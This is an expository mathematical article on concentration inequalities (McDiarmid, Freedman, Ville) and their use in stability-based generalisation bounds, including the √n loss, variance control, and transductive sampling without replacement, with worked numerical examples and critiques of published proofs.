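For a function of sensitivity c, applying the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for martingale differences of absolute value at most d, with d = c, would double the allowed deviation, because each difference lies in an interval of length c rather than 2c. In *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, Devroye (1991) credits the extension to martingales to Hoeffding in 1963 and Azuma in 1967, and the version for general functions to McDiarmid in 1989. Bousquet and colleagues later used a moment form of McDiarmid's inequality, ‖f(S) − E[f(S)]‖ₚ ≤ 2c√(np) for p ≥ 2.

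When f is the average loss of a fixed model, replacing one example changes it by at most L/n, and setting c = L/n in McDiarmid's inequality gives exactly Hoeffding's inequality. Devroye applied McDiarmid's inequality to a more complicated function, the error of a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each data point. The error is the total area between the estimated and true density curves. For non-negative bumps of a fixed shape and width, replacing one data point changes this area by at most 2/n. With 10,000 points, the error therefore exceeds its mean by more than 0.031 on at most 1% of samples, whatever the true density.

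McDiarmid's inequality controls only the distance from the mean, so it can apply even when the mean is unknown. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* gives the example of the number of colours needed to colour a random graph so that no two linked vertices match. Shamir and Spencer proved in 1987, without finding the mean, that this number stays within order √n of its mean for a graph with n vertices.

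### The 2002 bound for uniform stability

To apply McDiarmid's inequality to the generalisation gap Gen(S), we need to bound how much the gap can change when one training example Zᵢ is replaced. The replacement changes the loss at every test point by at most γ, so the true risk, which is the average loss over test points, also changes by at most γ.

The training risk changes for two reasons. At each of the n − 1 unchanged examples, the new model's loss differs from the old one's by at most γ. In the i-th term both the model and the example change, so the difference can be as large as L. The average therefore changes by at most (n − 1)γ/n + L/n, which is less than γ + L/n. Adding the changes in the two risks gives

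c = 2γ + L/n.

McDiarmid's inequality and the bound on the expected gap together imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Gen(S) ≤ γ + (2γn + L) √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this in 2002 for stability under removing an example. With leave-one-out stability β, their theorem reads

R(A_S) ≤ R_S(A_S) + 2β + (4nβ + L) √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The two statements agree term by term, because leave-one-out stability β implies replace-one stability γ = 2β. When Feldman and Vondrak restated the theorem in 2018, they kept the constants 2 and 4 but defined γ by replacement, which makes the stability terms twice as large as necessary.

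Bousquet and Elisseeff proved almost the same bound for the leave-one-out estimate, with β instead of 2β as the first term. They concluded from the similarity that the method suits algorithms whose training error is close to their leave-one-out error. It cannot give good bounds for algorithms that only minimise training error, because their training error is usually far below their true error.

### The loss of a factor of √n

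The table shows the bound for n = 10,000, L = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Uniform stability γ | Bound on the expected gap | Bound on Gen(S) with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.0001 (1/n) | 0.0001 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 (1/√n) | 0.01 | 3.06 |

With γ = 1/n, the bound is three times the sampling error of a fixed model. The gap cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous once γ exceeds about 0.0032, where the bound passes 1. In the last row, the bound is about 300 times the bound on the expected gap.

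If γ = 1/√n, then as n grows the bound approaches √(2 log(1/δ)), which is 3.03 at δ = 0.01 and falls below 1 only if δ is above 0.6. The bound shrinks to zero only if γ falls faster than 1/√n, and shrinking at the rate 1/√n requires γ of order 1/n. Feldman and Vondrák point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) that regularised minimisation and gradient descent often achieve their best expected loss when γ is near 1/√n.

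At this level of stability, the cruder Chebyshev's inequality can give a better bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff also bounded the mean square of the gap directly, and under uniform stability their result is E[Gen(S)²] ≤ L²/(2n) + 3Lγ. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the mean square is at most about 0.03. Chebyshev's inequality then keeps the gap below 0.55 with probability 0.9, while the bounded-differences bound at the same confidence is 2.17. With probability 0.99, neither bound is useful, since even Chebyshev's inequality gives 1.73, which exceeds L.

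### Where the loss arises

McDiarmid's inequality cannot be improved by a factor of √n for functions in general. If each of n fair coin tosses adds either 0 or c to f, the sensitivity is c and the standard deviation is c√n/2, so deviations of order c√n occur. Raginsky and Sason describe sums of independent variables as the least concentrated functions, in the sense that they have the largest variance that limits on one-at-a-time changes allow. In such a sum, every step has its full width c on every sample.

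For every function of sensitivity c, the proof bounds the variance of each step by c²/4, the most that an interval of length c permits, and the total variance by nc²/4. This bound can be far too large. In a majority vote of 101 fair coin tosses, replacing one toss can reverse the result, so c = 1 and the bound is 101/4, but the true variance is only 1/4. The bound is too large by a factor of n for the variance and √n for the standard deviation. The first toss moves the expected result by only 0.04, because it matters only if the other 100 tosses tie. Zhao makes the general point that a change can have a large effect for the worst possible later data but a small effect on average over them.

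For the generalisation gap with n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the sensitivity c is 0.0201, so the proof allows for a variance of nc²/4 = 1.01. The gap lies between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1. The mean-square bound shows that the variance is at most 0.03, so the proof's allowance is at least 33 times the true variance.

The excess comes partly from treating the true risk and the training risk separately. Suppose each training example is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model's loss at every test point is 0.5 plus 0.001 times the sum of the 10,000 examples, cut off at 0 and 1. This algorithm has uniform stability γ = 0.002. Its true risk has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the small effects of individual examples do accumulate in proportion to √n. But the training risk always equals the true risk, so the gap is zero. The bound allows a gap of 0.62 at δ = 0.01 because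 it adds the two risks' sensitivities, even though their changes cancel.

For one replacement to change the gap by nearly 2γ, it must raise the loss by γ on fresh examples and lower it by γ on almost all the training examples, or the reverse. An algorithm can respond to a single example this way. Suppose the inputs are continuously distributed, so that no fresh example repeats a training example, and the first training example acts as a switch with two settings. In one setting, the loss is 0.5 − γ/2 on the other training examples and 0.5 + γ/2 everywhere else; in the other setting, the two values are swapped. Changing the setting changes the gap by almost 2γ, but replacing any other example leaves the gap unchanged. With γ = 0.01, the gap is always close to 0.01 or −0.01. The bounded-differences proof gives 3.06 because it allows all 10,000 examples to have the effect of the switch at once.

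For general martingales, Freedman's inequality avoids some of this waste by using each step's conditional variance instead of its worst-case width. For the generalisation gap, Feldman and Vondrak used the relationship between the two risks to reduce the √n loss to at most n^(1/4) in 2018 and to logarithmic factors in 2019.

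## Exponential supermartingales and Freedman's inequality

Freedman's 1975 inequality uses the variance of each step given the earlier examples, whereas McDiarmid's inequality uses the worst-case variance. For a uniformly stable algorithm, the conditional variances add up on average to far less than the worst case, so Freedman's inequality could in principle remove the √n loss. But these variances depend on the sample, and their sum may be large on an unlucky sample.

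Let M_t = D₁ + … + D_t be a martingale that starts at zero. For the generalisation gap, M_t is the expected gap given the first t examples, minus the expected gap before any example is known. The conditional variance of step t and the running total of these variances are

V_t = E[ D_t² | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1} ] and W_t = V₁ + … + V_t.

W_t is predictable, meaning that the first t − 1 examples determine it. In a majority vote over three fair coin tosses, the first two steps each have variance 1/16. The third has variance 1/4 if the first two tosses disagree and 0 if they agree. W₃ is therefore 3/8 or 1/8 with equal probability, and its mean of 1/4 equals the variance of the vote.

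### Bounding one step by its variance

Suppose a random variable X has mean zero and never exceeds b. Then for every λ > 0,

E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp( φ(λ) E[X²] ), where φ(λ) = (exp(λb) − 1 − λb) / b².

The proof uses the function g(x) = (eˣ − 1 − x)/x², with g(0) = 1/2. This function increases with x, because it equals the integral of (1 − s)e^{sx} over s from 0 to 1. Since λX ≤ λb, it follows that g(λX) ≤ g(λb), and multiplying both sides by λ²X² gives

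exp(λX) ≤ 1 + λX + φ(λ)X².

Taking expectations removes the middle term, and the inequality 1 + u ≤ eᵘ completes the proof. The proof requires X to be bounded only from above, so large negative values affect the result only through the variance.

For small λ, φ(λ) is close to λ²/2, so the exponent is about λ²/2 times the variance. The exponent in Hoeffding's lemma is λ²c²/8, which is λ²/2 times c²/4, the largest variance possible for a variable of width c. The two bounds differ most for steps that are usually tiny and occasionally large. Suppose X is 0.99 with probability 0.01 and −0.01 otherwise, so its width is 1 and its variance is 0.0099. At λ = 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds E[exp(X)] by 1.133, while the variance bound gives 1.0071, which matches the true value to four decimal places.

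### The exponential supermartingale

In the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, each step contributed a constant factor exp(λ²c²/8), which came out of the expectation. The new factor, exp(φ(λ)V_t), depends on the earlier examples, so it has to stay inside. Freedman's proof therefore divides by this factor at every step and follows the process

Y_t = exp( λM_t − φ(λ)W_t ), with Y₀ = 1.

Once the first t − 1 examples are known, Y_{t−1} and V_t are fixed numbers, and only D_t is still random. The one-step bound then gives

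E[ Y_t | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1} ] = Y_{t−1} · exp(−φ(λ)V_t) · E[ exp(λD_t) | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1} ] ≤ Y_{t−1}.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Y_t is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so E[Yₙ] ≤ 1 for every λ > 0, whatever the conditional variances are.

### Freedman's inequality

On any sample where Mₙ ≥ ε and Wₙ ≤ v, the process ends at Yₙ ≥ exp(λε − φ(λ)v). Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 can be that large:

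P( Mₙ ≥ ε and Wₙ ≤ v ) ≤ exp( −λε + φ(λ)v ).

Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives λ = (1/b) log(1 + bε/v), and with this choice

P( Mₙ ≥ ε and Wₙ ≤ v ) ≤ exp( −(v/b²) h(bε/v) ), where h(u) = (1 + u) log(1 + u) − u.

Because h(u) ≥ u²/(2 + 2u/3), the bound simplifies to the form that most papers quote:

P( Mₙ ≥ ε and Wₙ ≤ v ) ≤ exp( −ε² / (2(v + bε/3)) ).

Tropp (2011) explains in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* that small deviations behave like those of a normal variable with variance v, while much larger ones have a tail like that of a Poisson variable, on a scale set by b. He also proves a version for martingales whose values are symmetric d × d matrices, where the largest eigenvalue replaces Mₙ and the probability bound grows only by a factor of d.

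Tropp's statement, like Freedman's original, bounds the probability that M_t ≥ ε and W_t ≤ v at any time t, not only at the final step. Using Ville's inequality instead of Markov's gives this extension without weakening the bound. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale Y_t ever reaches a level c with probability at most Y₀/c. If we stop the process when it first reaches c, it is still a supermartingale, so its expected final value is at most Y₀, and its final value is at least c whenever it reached that level. The blog post *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* points out that some papers overlook this extension and add an unnecessary union bound over time. With 10,000 steps, the union bound adds log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 to log(1/δ).

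If the steps are independent, the conditional variances are constants and Freedman's inequality reduces to Bernstein's inequality for sums. Take a fixed classifier with a true error of 1%, tested on 10,000 examples. Each 0–1 loss has variance 0.0099, so the variances sum to v = 99. At δ = 0.05, the test error exceeds the true error by at most about 0.0025 according to Bernstein's inequality, and by at most 0.012 according to Hoeffding's.

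### Solving for the deviation

Write ℓ = log(1/δ). Setting the simplified tail equal to δ gives the quadratic equation ε² = 2vℓ + (2/3)bℓε. Its positive root is bℓ/3 + √(b²ℓ²/9 + 2vℓ), and splitting the square root gives the common statement that, except with probability δ,

Mₙ ≤ √(2vℓ) + (2b/3)ℓ or Wₙ > v.

Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, uses a two-sided version of this, which doubles the failure probability.

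The constant 2b/3 is twice as large as necessary. Expanding φ(λ) as a power series and using k! ≥ 2·3^{k−2} gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/(2(1 − λb/3)) for λ < 3/b. The exponential bound then equals at most δ when

ε = λv / (2(1 − λb/3)) + ℓ/λ.

The best λ is √(2ℓ) / (√v + b√(2ℓ)/3), which gives ε = √(2vℓ) + (b/3)ℓ. The simplified tail follows from the same estimate with the convenient but suboptimal choice λ = ε/(v + bε/3), so bounds derived from that tail have a worse constant.

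The table compares the resulting deviations for v = 1 and b = 1.

| Form of the bound | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound with h, solved numerically | 3.32 | 8.91 |
| √(2vℓ) + (b/3)ℓ | 3.45 | 9.86 |
| Simplified tail, solved exactly | 3.64 | 11.59 |
| √(2vℓ) + (2b/3)ℓ | 4.44 | 14.47 |

The choice of form matters little when v is much larger than b²ℓ, because the square-root term then dominates all four.

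### The variance is random

Freedman's inequality limits the probability that Mₙ is large while Wₙ is small. A generalisation bound has to limit the probability that Mₙ is large at all, which requires a second term:

P( Mₙ ≥ ε ) ≤ P( Mₙ ≥ ε and Wₙ ≤ v ) + P( Wₙ > v ).

Setting v to the mean of Wₙ and ignoring the second term can badly underestimate the probability of a large deviation. Suppose a process takes 10,000 steps of 1 or −1 by fair coin toss with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays at zero. Wₙ is either 10,000 or 0, with mean 100. With v = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sharper formula gives a deviation of 57.2, but the process ends above that level in about 0.28% of runs, which is about 2,800 times δ.

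One also cannot discard the samples with Wₙ > v and apply the inequality to the rest. Whether Wₙ stays below v depends on later examples, so conditioning on it changes the distribution of the earlier steps, which may then no longer have mean zero. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026) warn against the same shortcut in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, where the event is that no noise term is unusually large. One can instead stop the martingale just before W_t would exceed v. Because W_t is known one step ahead, the decision to stop uses only past examples, and the stopped process is still a martingale.

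### Controlling the variance, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a value v that Wₙ never exceeds. The second term is then zero, but v has to cover the worst sample. If all that is known is that f has replace-one sensitivity c, the best such value is nc²/4, and Freedman's inequality gives

c√(nℓ/2) + cℓ/3.

The first term is exactly McDiarmid's bound, so the extra work only adds the second term to it. This remedy helps when something other than the sensitivity keeps the variances small on every sample, as with the 1% classifier.

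A separate tail bound on Wₙ allows a smaller v but adds a second failure probability. If only the mean of Wₙ is known, Markov's inequality gives Wₙ ≤ E[Wₙ]/δ′ with probability at least 1 − δ′, and the main term of the deviation grows by a factor of 1/√δ′. Zhang, Zhang and Mo accept this factor in one of their results on sequential learning, where the total variance depends on how far the learner's successive choices are from the best one. They stop the process if the total exceeds 1/δ′ times its expected value.

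Peng avoids the power of δ in an analysis of temporal-difference learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of a decision rule from a stream of observations. His lemma concerns a sum of non-negative terms, each determined by the current state of a Markov process. If the expected sum is at most K from every possible starting state, the actual sum exceeds 2Kℓ with probability at most 2e^{−ℓ}. The proof applies the bound on the mean again from each state that the process reaches, which shows that the k-th moment of the sum is at most k!Kᵏ. Taking v = 2Kℓ in Freedman's inequality then gives a deviation of

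2ℓ√K + (b/3)ℓ,

with a total failure probability of 3e^{−ℓ}. The dependence on δ is again logarithmic, but the main term now grows like log(1/δ) instead of its square root. A variance with an exponential tail has turned a sub-Gaussian bound into a sub-exponential one.

The remaining method, called peeling, applies Freedman's inequality at several values of v at once. Choose levels that double from a small value up to the largest possible Wₙ, and give each of the J levels a failure probability of δ/J. Whatever Wₙ turns out to be, some level lies between Wₙ and 2Wₙ, unless Wₙ is below the lowest level. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

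Mₙ ≤ 2√( Wₙ log(J/δ) ) + (b/3) log(J/δ),

with the lowest level in place of 2Wₙ when Wₙ is very small. If no conditional variance exceeds 1 and n = 10,000, 15 levels are enough to cover the range from 1 to n. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm rises from 13.8 to 16.5.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses peeling to study predictors whose stated probabilities should be accurate within many groups of people. The conditional variances are at most the frequency with which the predictor states a given probability, so the bound is tighter for probabilities it rarely states. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* goes further and uses infinitely many values of λ, with failure probabilities that add up to less than δ. For b = 1, the bound holds at all times and needs no upper limit on the variance. When Wₙ ≥ 1, it replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/δ) + log 2 + 2 log(1 + log Wₙ), which adds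 about 5.3 for Wₙ = 10,000. Its constants are also somewhat larger.

Peeling removes the need to choose v in advance, but its bound still contains Wₙ, so a fixed bound on the deviation also requires showing that Wₙ is small. *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications* (2013) proves an inequality in which the sum of the squared steps, D₁² + … + Dₙ², replaces the sum of their conditional variances. It requires a lower limit on each step instead of an upper one, because a large upward step adds its square to the sum. In some sequential problems the steps are observable, so we can compute this version of the bound from data, but for the generalisation gap neither sum is observable, because each step is a change in an expectation over the unknown distribution.

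### The mean square of the generalisation gap

Different steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so the mean of Wₙ is the variance of the gap:

E[Wₙ] = E[D₁²] + … + E[Dₙ²] = Var(Gen(S)).

Feldman and Vondrak proved in 2018 that uniform stability γ keeps this variance small. For losses between 0 and L, their bound is

E[Gen(S)²] ≤ 16γ² + 2L²/n.

This bound replaces the term 3Lγ in Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound with 16γ². With n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound on the mean square of the gap falls from about 0.03 to 0.0018. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is then below about 0.42 with probability at least 0.99, whereas both 2002 bounds exceed L. Feldman and Vondrak note that the expected absolute gap can itself be of order γ + L/√n, so the new bound can be improved only in its constants.

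The proof tests each training example on a model that was not trained on it. Let gᵢ be the average, over the replacement Z′ᵢ, of

R(A_Sⁱ) − ℓ(A_Sⁱ, Zᵢ).

Since the model A_Sⁱ does not depend on Zᵢ, gᵢ averages to zero over Zᵢ when the other examples are fixed. It lies between −L and L, and replacing any other example changes it by at most 2γ.

1. In the mean square of (1/n) Σ gᵢ, the n squared terms together contribute at most L²/n.
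2. For i ≠ j, let gᵢ′ be gᵢ with Z_j replaced by a fresh example, and g_j′ be g_j with Zᵢ replaced. Then E[gᵢg_j] = E[(gᵢ − gᵢ′)(g_j − g_j′)], because the other three products average to zero. For instance, gᵢ′ does not depend on Z_j, and g_j averages to zero over Z_j.
3. Each bracket is at most 2γ in absolute value, so E[gᵢg_j] is at most 4γ², and the mean square of the average is at most 4γ² + L²/n.
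4. Uniform stability puts Gen(S) within 2γ of this average. Since (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², the mean square of Gen(S) is at most 2(4γ² + L²/n) + 8γ², which is the stated bound.

Bousquet and colleagues gave the short argument for the cross terms and use it to explain the √n loss in the 2002 bound. The parts of gᵢ that depend on the other examples are only weakly correlated, with E[gᵢg_j] at most 0.0004 when γ = 0.01, but the 2002 bound would be the same if they were all copies of a single random variable.

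### What Freedman's inequality would give for a stable algorithm

The following calculation, which does not appear in any of these papers, substitutes the second-moment bound into Freedman's inequality. No step exceeds the gap's replace-one sensitivity, c = 2γ + L/n. For n = 10,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.01, the mean of Wₙ is at most 0.0018, about 1/560 of the worst-case bound, nc²/4.

Suppose that, for some constant K, the total variance satisfied

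Wₙ ≤ K( γ²ℓ + L²/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Freedman's inequality would then give, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

Mₙ ≤ √(2K) · ( γℓ + L√(ℓ/n) ) + (2γ + L/n)ℓ/3.

The last term is of no larger order than the others when ℓ ≤ n, and for smaller δ the sampling term already exceeds L. Adding the expected gap, which is at most γ, gives a bound of order γ log(1/δ) + L√(log(1/δ)/n), the optimal rate for uniform stability. Wₙ may therefore exceed its mean by a factor of log(1/δ), but only in the part that comes from γ². If the L²/n part grew by the same factor, the sampling term would become L log(1/δ)/√n.

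Uniform stability does not directly supply this condition. Bounding Wₙ with Markov's inequality and then applying Freedman's inequality gives a worse result than Chebyshev's inequality alone. At a total failure probability of 0.01, split equally between the Markov and Freedman steps, the bounds are 0.36 on Wₙ and about 2.0 on the deviation, compared with a deviation bound of 0.42 from Chebyshev's inequality. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to Wₙ does not help either, because uniform stability allows one early example to change the variances of most later steps.

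Peng's approach would need the expected remaining variance to be small however the sample begins. The second-moment bound cannot guarantee this, because it relies on every example being random. Once the first half of the sample is fixed, the terms gᵢ for that half no longer average to zero, and changes in the second half can shift them all in the same direction.

### A quadratic example

An example built from coin tosses shows how far apart the typical and worst-case variances can be. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent signs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, let Tᵢ be the sum of the first i signs, and let

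Q = (γ/n)(Tₙ² − n).

Bousquet and colleagues use this quantity, up to scaling, to show that their main moment inequality cannot be improved by more than a logarithmic factor. It arises in learning when an algorithm's loss at an example with sign x is a constant minus γxTₙ. The average of x over fresh examples is zero, so the true risk is the constant, the training risk is lower by γTₙ²/n, and the gap is Q + γ. Reversing one training sign changes the loss at any point by 2γ, so the algorithm is uniformly stable. However, its losses can range over an interval of length 2γn, which is 200 for n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, so it violates the requirement that losses stay between 0 and L. Dewasurendra's 2026 construction settles the matter for bounded losses.

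The martingale analysis of Q is not in the paper by Bousquet and colleagues, but it takes only a few lines. Since Xᵢ² = 1, Tᵢ² − Tᵢ₋₁² = 2XᵢTᵢ₋₁ + 1. Adding these equations and subtracting n shows that Q is the sum of the steps

Dᵢ = (2γ/n) Xᵢ Tᵢ₋₁.

Each step has mean zero given the earlier signs and is less than 2γ in absolute value. Its size is known in advance and only its direction is random, so the conditional variance is Dᵢ² itself, and

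Wₙ = (4γ²/n²) · ( T₀² + T₁² + … + Tₙ₋₁² ).

The mean of Tᵢ² is i, so the mean of Wₙ is 2γ²(n − 1)/n, or about 2γ². If all the signs agree, Tᵢ² = i² and Wₙ is about (4/3)γ²n. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the mean of Wₙ is 0.0002 and the worst case is 1.33, which has probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

Using the mean in place of Wₙ also fails for Q. With v = 2γ², b = 2γ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sharper formula gives a deviation of 16.6γ. But Q exceeds 16.6γ whenever |Tₙ| exceeds 4.2√n, which happens with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and this is 27 times the permitted δ.

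Peng's lemma does not help either. After n/2 signs that all agree, the expected remaining variance is about γ²n/2, so K would have to be at least 0.5 instead of 0.0002. But Q has a simple structure that allows a direct argument, because every conditional variance depends on the same random walk. The process exp(λTᵢ − λ²i/2) is a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality shows that |Tᵢ| stays below √(2nℓ) at all times up to n, except with probability 2e^{−ℓ}. On that event, Wₙ ≤ 8γ²ℓ, and Freedman's inequality gives

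Q ≤ 4γℓ + (2γ/3)ℓ,

with a total failure probability of 3e^{−ℓ}. This is the right order, because for small δ the level that Q exceeds with probability δ is close to 2γ log(1/δ).

| Bound on Q at δ = 0.01, with n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 | Value |
|---|---|
| McDiarmid's inequality | 6.07 |
| Freedman's inequality with the worst-case Wₙ | 3.53 |
| Freedman's inequality with the tail bound on Wₙ | 0.27 |
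| Level that Q exceeds with probability 0.01 | 0.056 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the tail bound on Wₙ, which used the explicit formula for the variances. A general stable algorithm has no such formula, and the proofs that reach the optimal rate for every uniformly stable algorithm use other methods.

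## Swap sensitivity when data are drawn without replacement

Besides randomised experiments, swap sensitivity applies to two common learning settings in which the data are a random subset of a fixed list. A researcher with 1,000 labelled images may pick 800 at random for training and test the model on the other 200. In transductive learning, an algorithm sees every input on the list but only some of the labels, and has to predict the rest. In all three cases, only the choice of subset is random, so the guarantees need no assumption about where the list came from, but they cover only the units on it.

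Below, n is the size of the whole list, n₁ is the size of the random subset S, and n₀ = n − n₁ is the number of units left out.

Each draw removes a unit from the pool and so changes the distribution of the later draws. The members of S therefore depend on each other, which invalidates a step in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality.

The dependence between units drawn without replacement only helps when bounding a sample mean. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2015) recounts that Hoeffding proved his inequality holds unchanged in this setting. In 1974, Serfling tightened the bound by multiplying the allowed deviation by √(1 − (n₁ − 1)/n), which more than halves it when the sample contains n₁ = 800 of n = 1,000 units. The generalisation gap of a learning algorithm is not a sample mean, so it needs a more general argument.

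### The swap martingale

Let f be any function of the subset S. Song puts all n units in a uniformly random order and lets the first n₁ of them form S. Revealing the units one at a time gives a Doob martingale M_t, with steps D_t = M_t − M_{t−1}.

Let I be the t-th unit. Given only the first t − 1 units, the rest of S is a random choice from the n − t + 1 units that remain, and it misses any particular one of them with probability

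α_t = n₀/(n − t + 1).

M_{t−1} averages f over sets that contain I and sets that do not, whereas M_t averages only over sets that contain it. The step D_t is therefore α_t times the difference between the average of f with I and the average without I. Exchanging I for a random unit J outside S turns a random set with I into a random set without it, so

D_t = −α_t · E[ f(S with I exchanged for J) − f(S) ].

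The expectation averages the swap sensitivity over J and the unrevealed members of S. The minus sign appears because the swap takes I out of the set, while revealing I puts it in.

For example, let f be the mean of two numbers drawn from {0, 0, 0, 1}. Its expected value is 1/4, and α₁ = 2/4 = 1/2. If the first number is the 1, exchanging it for any other number lowers the mean by 1/2, so D₁ = 1/4. If the first number is a 0, the exchange raises the mean by 1/2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise changes nothing. The average increase is 1/6, so D₁ = −1/12.

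| Numbers in order | Probability | D₁ | D₂ | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | −1/12 | −1/6 | 0 |

### A bound from the largest swap

Suppose no swap changes f by more than c. To see how much D_t can vary, pair each set that has unit x in position t with one that has x′ there. If the set with x also includes x′, exchanging their positions gives a set with the same members, so f has the same value on both. If it doesn't, replacing x with x′ is a single swap and changes f by at most c. Sets of this second kind are a fraction n₀/(n − t) of the total, so D_t lies in an interval of length n₀c/(n − t). In the example, c = 1/2 and the first interval has length 1/3, which is exactly the distance from −1/12 to 1/4.

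Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, used this pairing argument to prove a version of McDiarmid's inequality for sampling without replacement:

P( f(S) − E[f(S)] ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −2ε²/(αc²) ),

where α = n₁n₀/(n − 1/2) · 1/(1 − 1/(2 max(n₁, n₀))), which is close to n₁n₀/n for large n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is then at most about

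c √( n₁n₀ log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This is McDiarmid's bound for n₁ independent examples, multiplied by √(n₀/n). El-Yaniv and Pechyony had proved a slightly weaker inequality by a longer argument. In 2006 they published stability bounds for transductive classification.

### Uniform transductive stability

A transductive algorithm has uniform stability γ if exchanging one training unit for one left-out unit changes the loss at any of the n units by at most γ. The gap is now the average loss on the left-out units minus the average loss on the training units. Since a swap turns one random split into another equally likely one, the expected gap is at most γ in absolute value. A single swap changes the gap by at most 2γ + L/n₁ + L/n₀. Cortes and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

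gap ≤ γ + (2γ + L/n₁ + L/n₀) √( α log(1/δ) / 2 ).

The bound is stated for regression with squared loss. It has the same structure as Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound and the same weakness, which is that it becomes vacuous when γ is as large as 1/√n₁. With 1,000 training units, 9,000 left out, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.14 if γ = 0.001, but 2.96 if γ = 1/√n₁, or about 0.032.

Some widely used algorithms are less stable than that. Cortes and colleagues examined three methods that spread labels across a graph of similar points. For one of them, the consistency method, they showed that a swap can change a prediction by at most √2 times the largest possible label, however many points there are. They also proved a lower bound showing that, under some assumptions, the instability is real. Adding a constraint to the optimisation problem makes these methods stable.

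Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, apply transductive stability to graph neural networks, which describe each node of a network by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. The algorithm sees the whole graph but only some of the labels. Their bound assumes that the labelled nodes or links fall into K groups, such that the losses of any trained model differ by at most ε within a group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is then at most

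2ε + LK (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀) √( 2(K + 1) log 2 + 2 log(1/δ) ) + κβ,

where β is the most that a swap changes a prediction and κ is the most that the loss changes per unit change in the prediction.

Here the stability term has no factor of √n, but the factor K weakens the bound considerably. With only 10 groups, 10,000 training nodes, 10,000 left out, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is 0.92. Most of this seems avoidable, based on a calculation that appears in neither paper. The proof by Vasileiou and colleagues counts the training nodes in each combination of groups and allows one step to change the count by as much as the number of groups in the combination, although a swap changes it by at most 1. Using the inequality of Cortes and colleagues instead reduces the middle term to about 0.03. It also makes the stability term unnecessary, because if every group has close to its proportional share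 of training nodes, the gap is small for every model whose losses nearly agree within groups, however that model depends on the sample.

Other work on transductive learning uses the complexity of the model class instead of stability. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) proves a variance-based inequality for the largest gap over the class. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the resulting bound is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

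### Using the variance of the swaps

A bound based on the largest swap treats every swap as if it could be that large. Song uses Freedman's inequality to take account of how large the swaps usually are. Let V* be the sum of the conditional variances of the steps D_t, and let R* be the largest absolute value that any step could take, given the units revealed before it. His bound is

P( f(S) − E[f(S)] ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −ε² / (2(V* + R*ε/3)) ).

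He also gives a two-sided form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(S) − E[f(S)]| ≤ √( 2V* log(2/δ) ) + (R*/3) log(2/δ).

Suppose a fixed classifier gets 10 of 1,000 examples wrong, and f is its error rate on a random 100 of them. Swapping a misclassified example for a correctly classified one changes f by 0.01. At δ = 0.01, the bound based on the largest swap allows the sample error rate to exceed the true rate of 0.01 by up to 0.144. Most swaps replace one correctly classified example with another and leave f unchanged, so V* is at most 0.000095. The one-sided variance bound therefore allows an excess of up to 0.045.

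### V* and R* depend on the order of the draws

Song's proof has a gap. Freedman's inequality needs constants for the variance level and the step limit, but the proof uses the realised values V* and R*, which are random. In the example with {0, 0, 0, 1}, revealing the 1 first gives V* = 1/48 and R* = 1/4, while revealing a 0 first gives V* = 11/144 and R* = 1/3. Song defends this by conditioning on the realised sequence of variances and ranges. But V* = 1/48 occurs only if the 1 is revealed first, and then the first step is certain to be +1/4. Under this conditioning the step no longer has mean zero, so Freedman's argument does not apply.

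The general corollary behind the proof is false for some martingales. One counterexample is a random walk that adds 1 or −1 by fair coin toss, so its total variance after t steps is t. For any ℓ > 0, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the walk will at some point exceed √(2tℓ) + ℓ/3. If the walk stops there, over a long enough period it ends above the bound with probability close to 1, but under the corollary this probability would be at most e^{−ℓ}. This walk does not come from sampling without replacement, so Song's bound for random subsets may still be true.

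To repair the proof, one can use constants v and r that V* and R* never exceed, or choose smaller values and add the probability that V* exceeds v or R* exceeds r.

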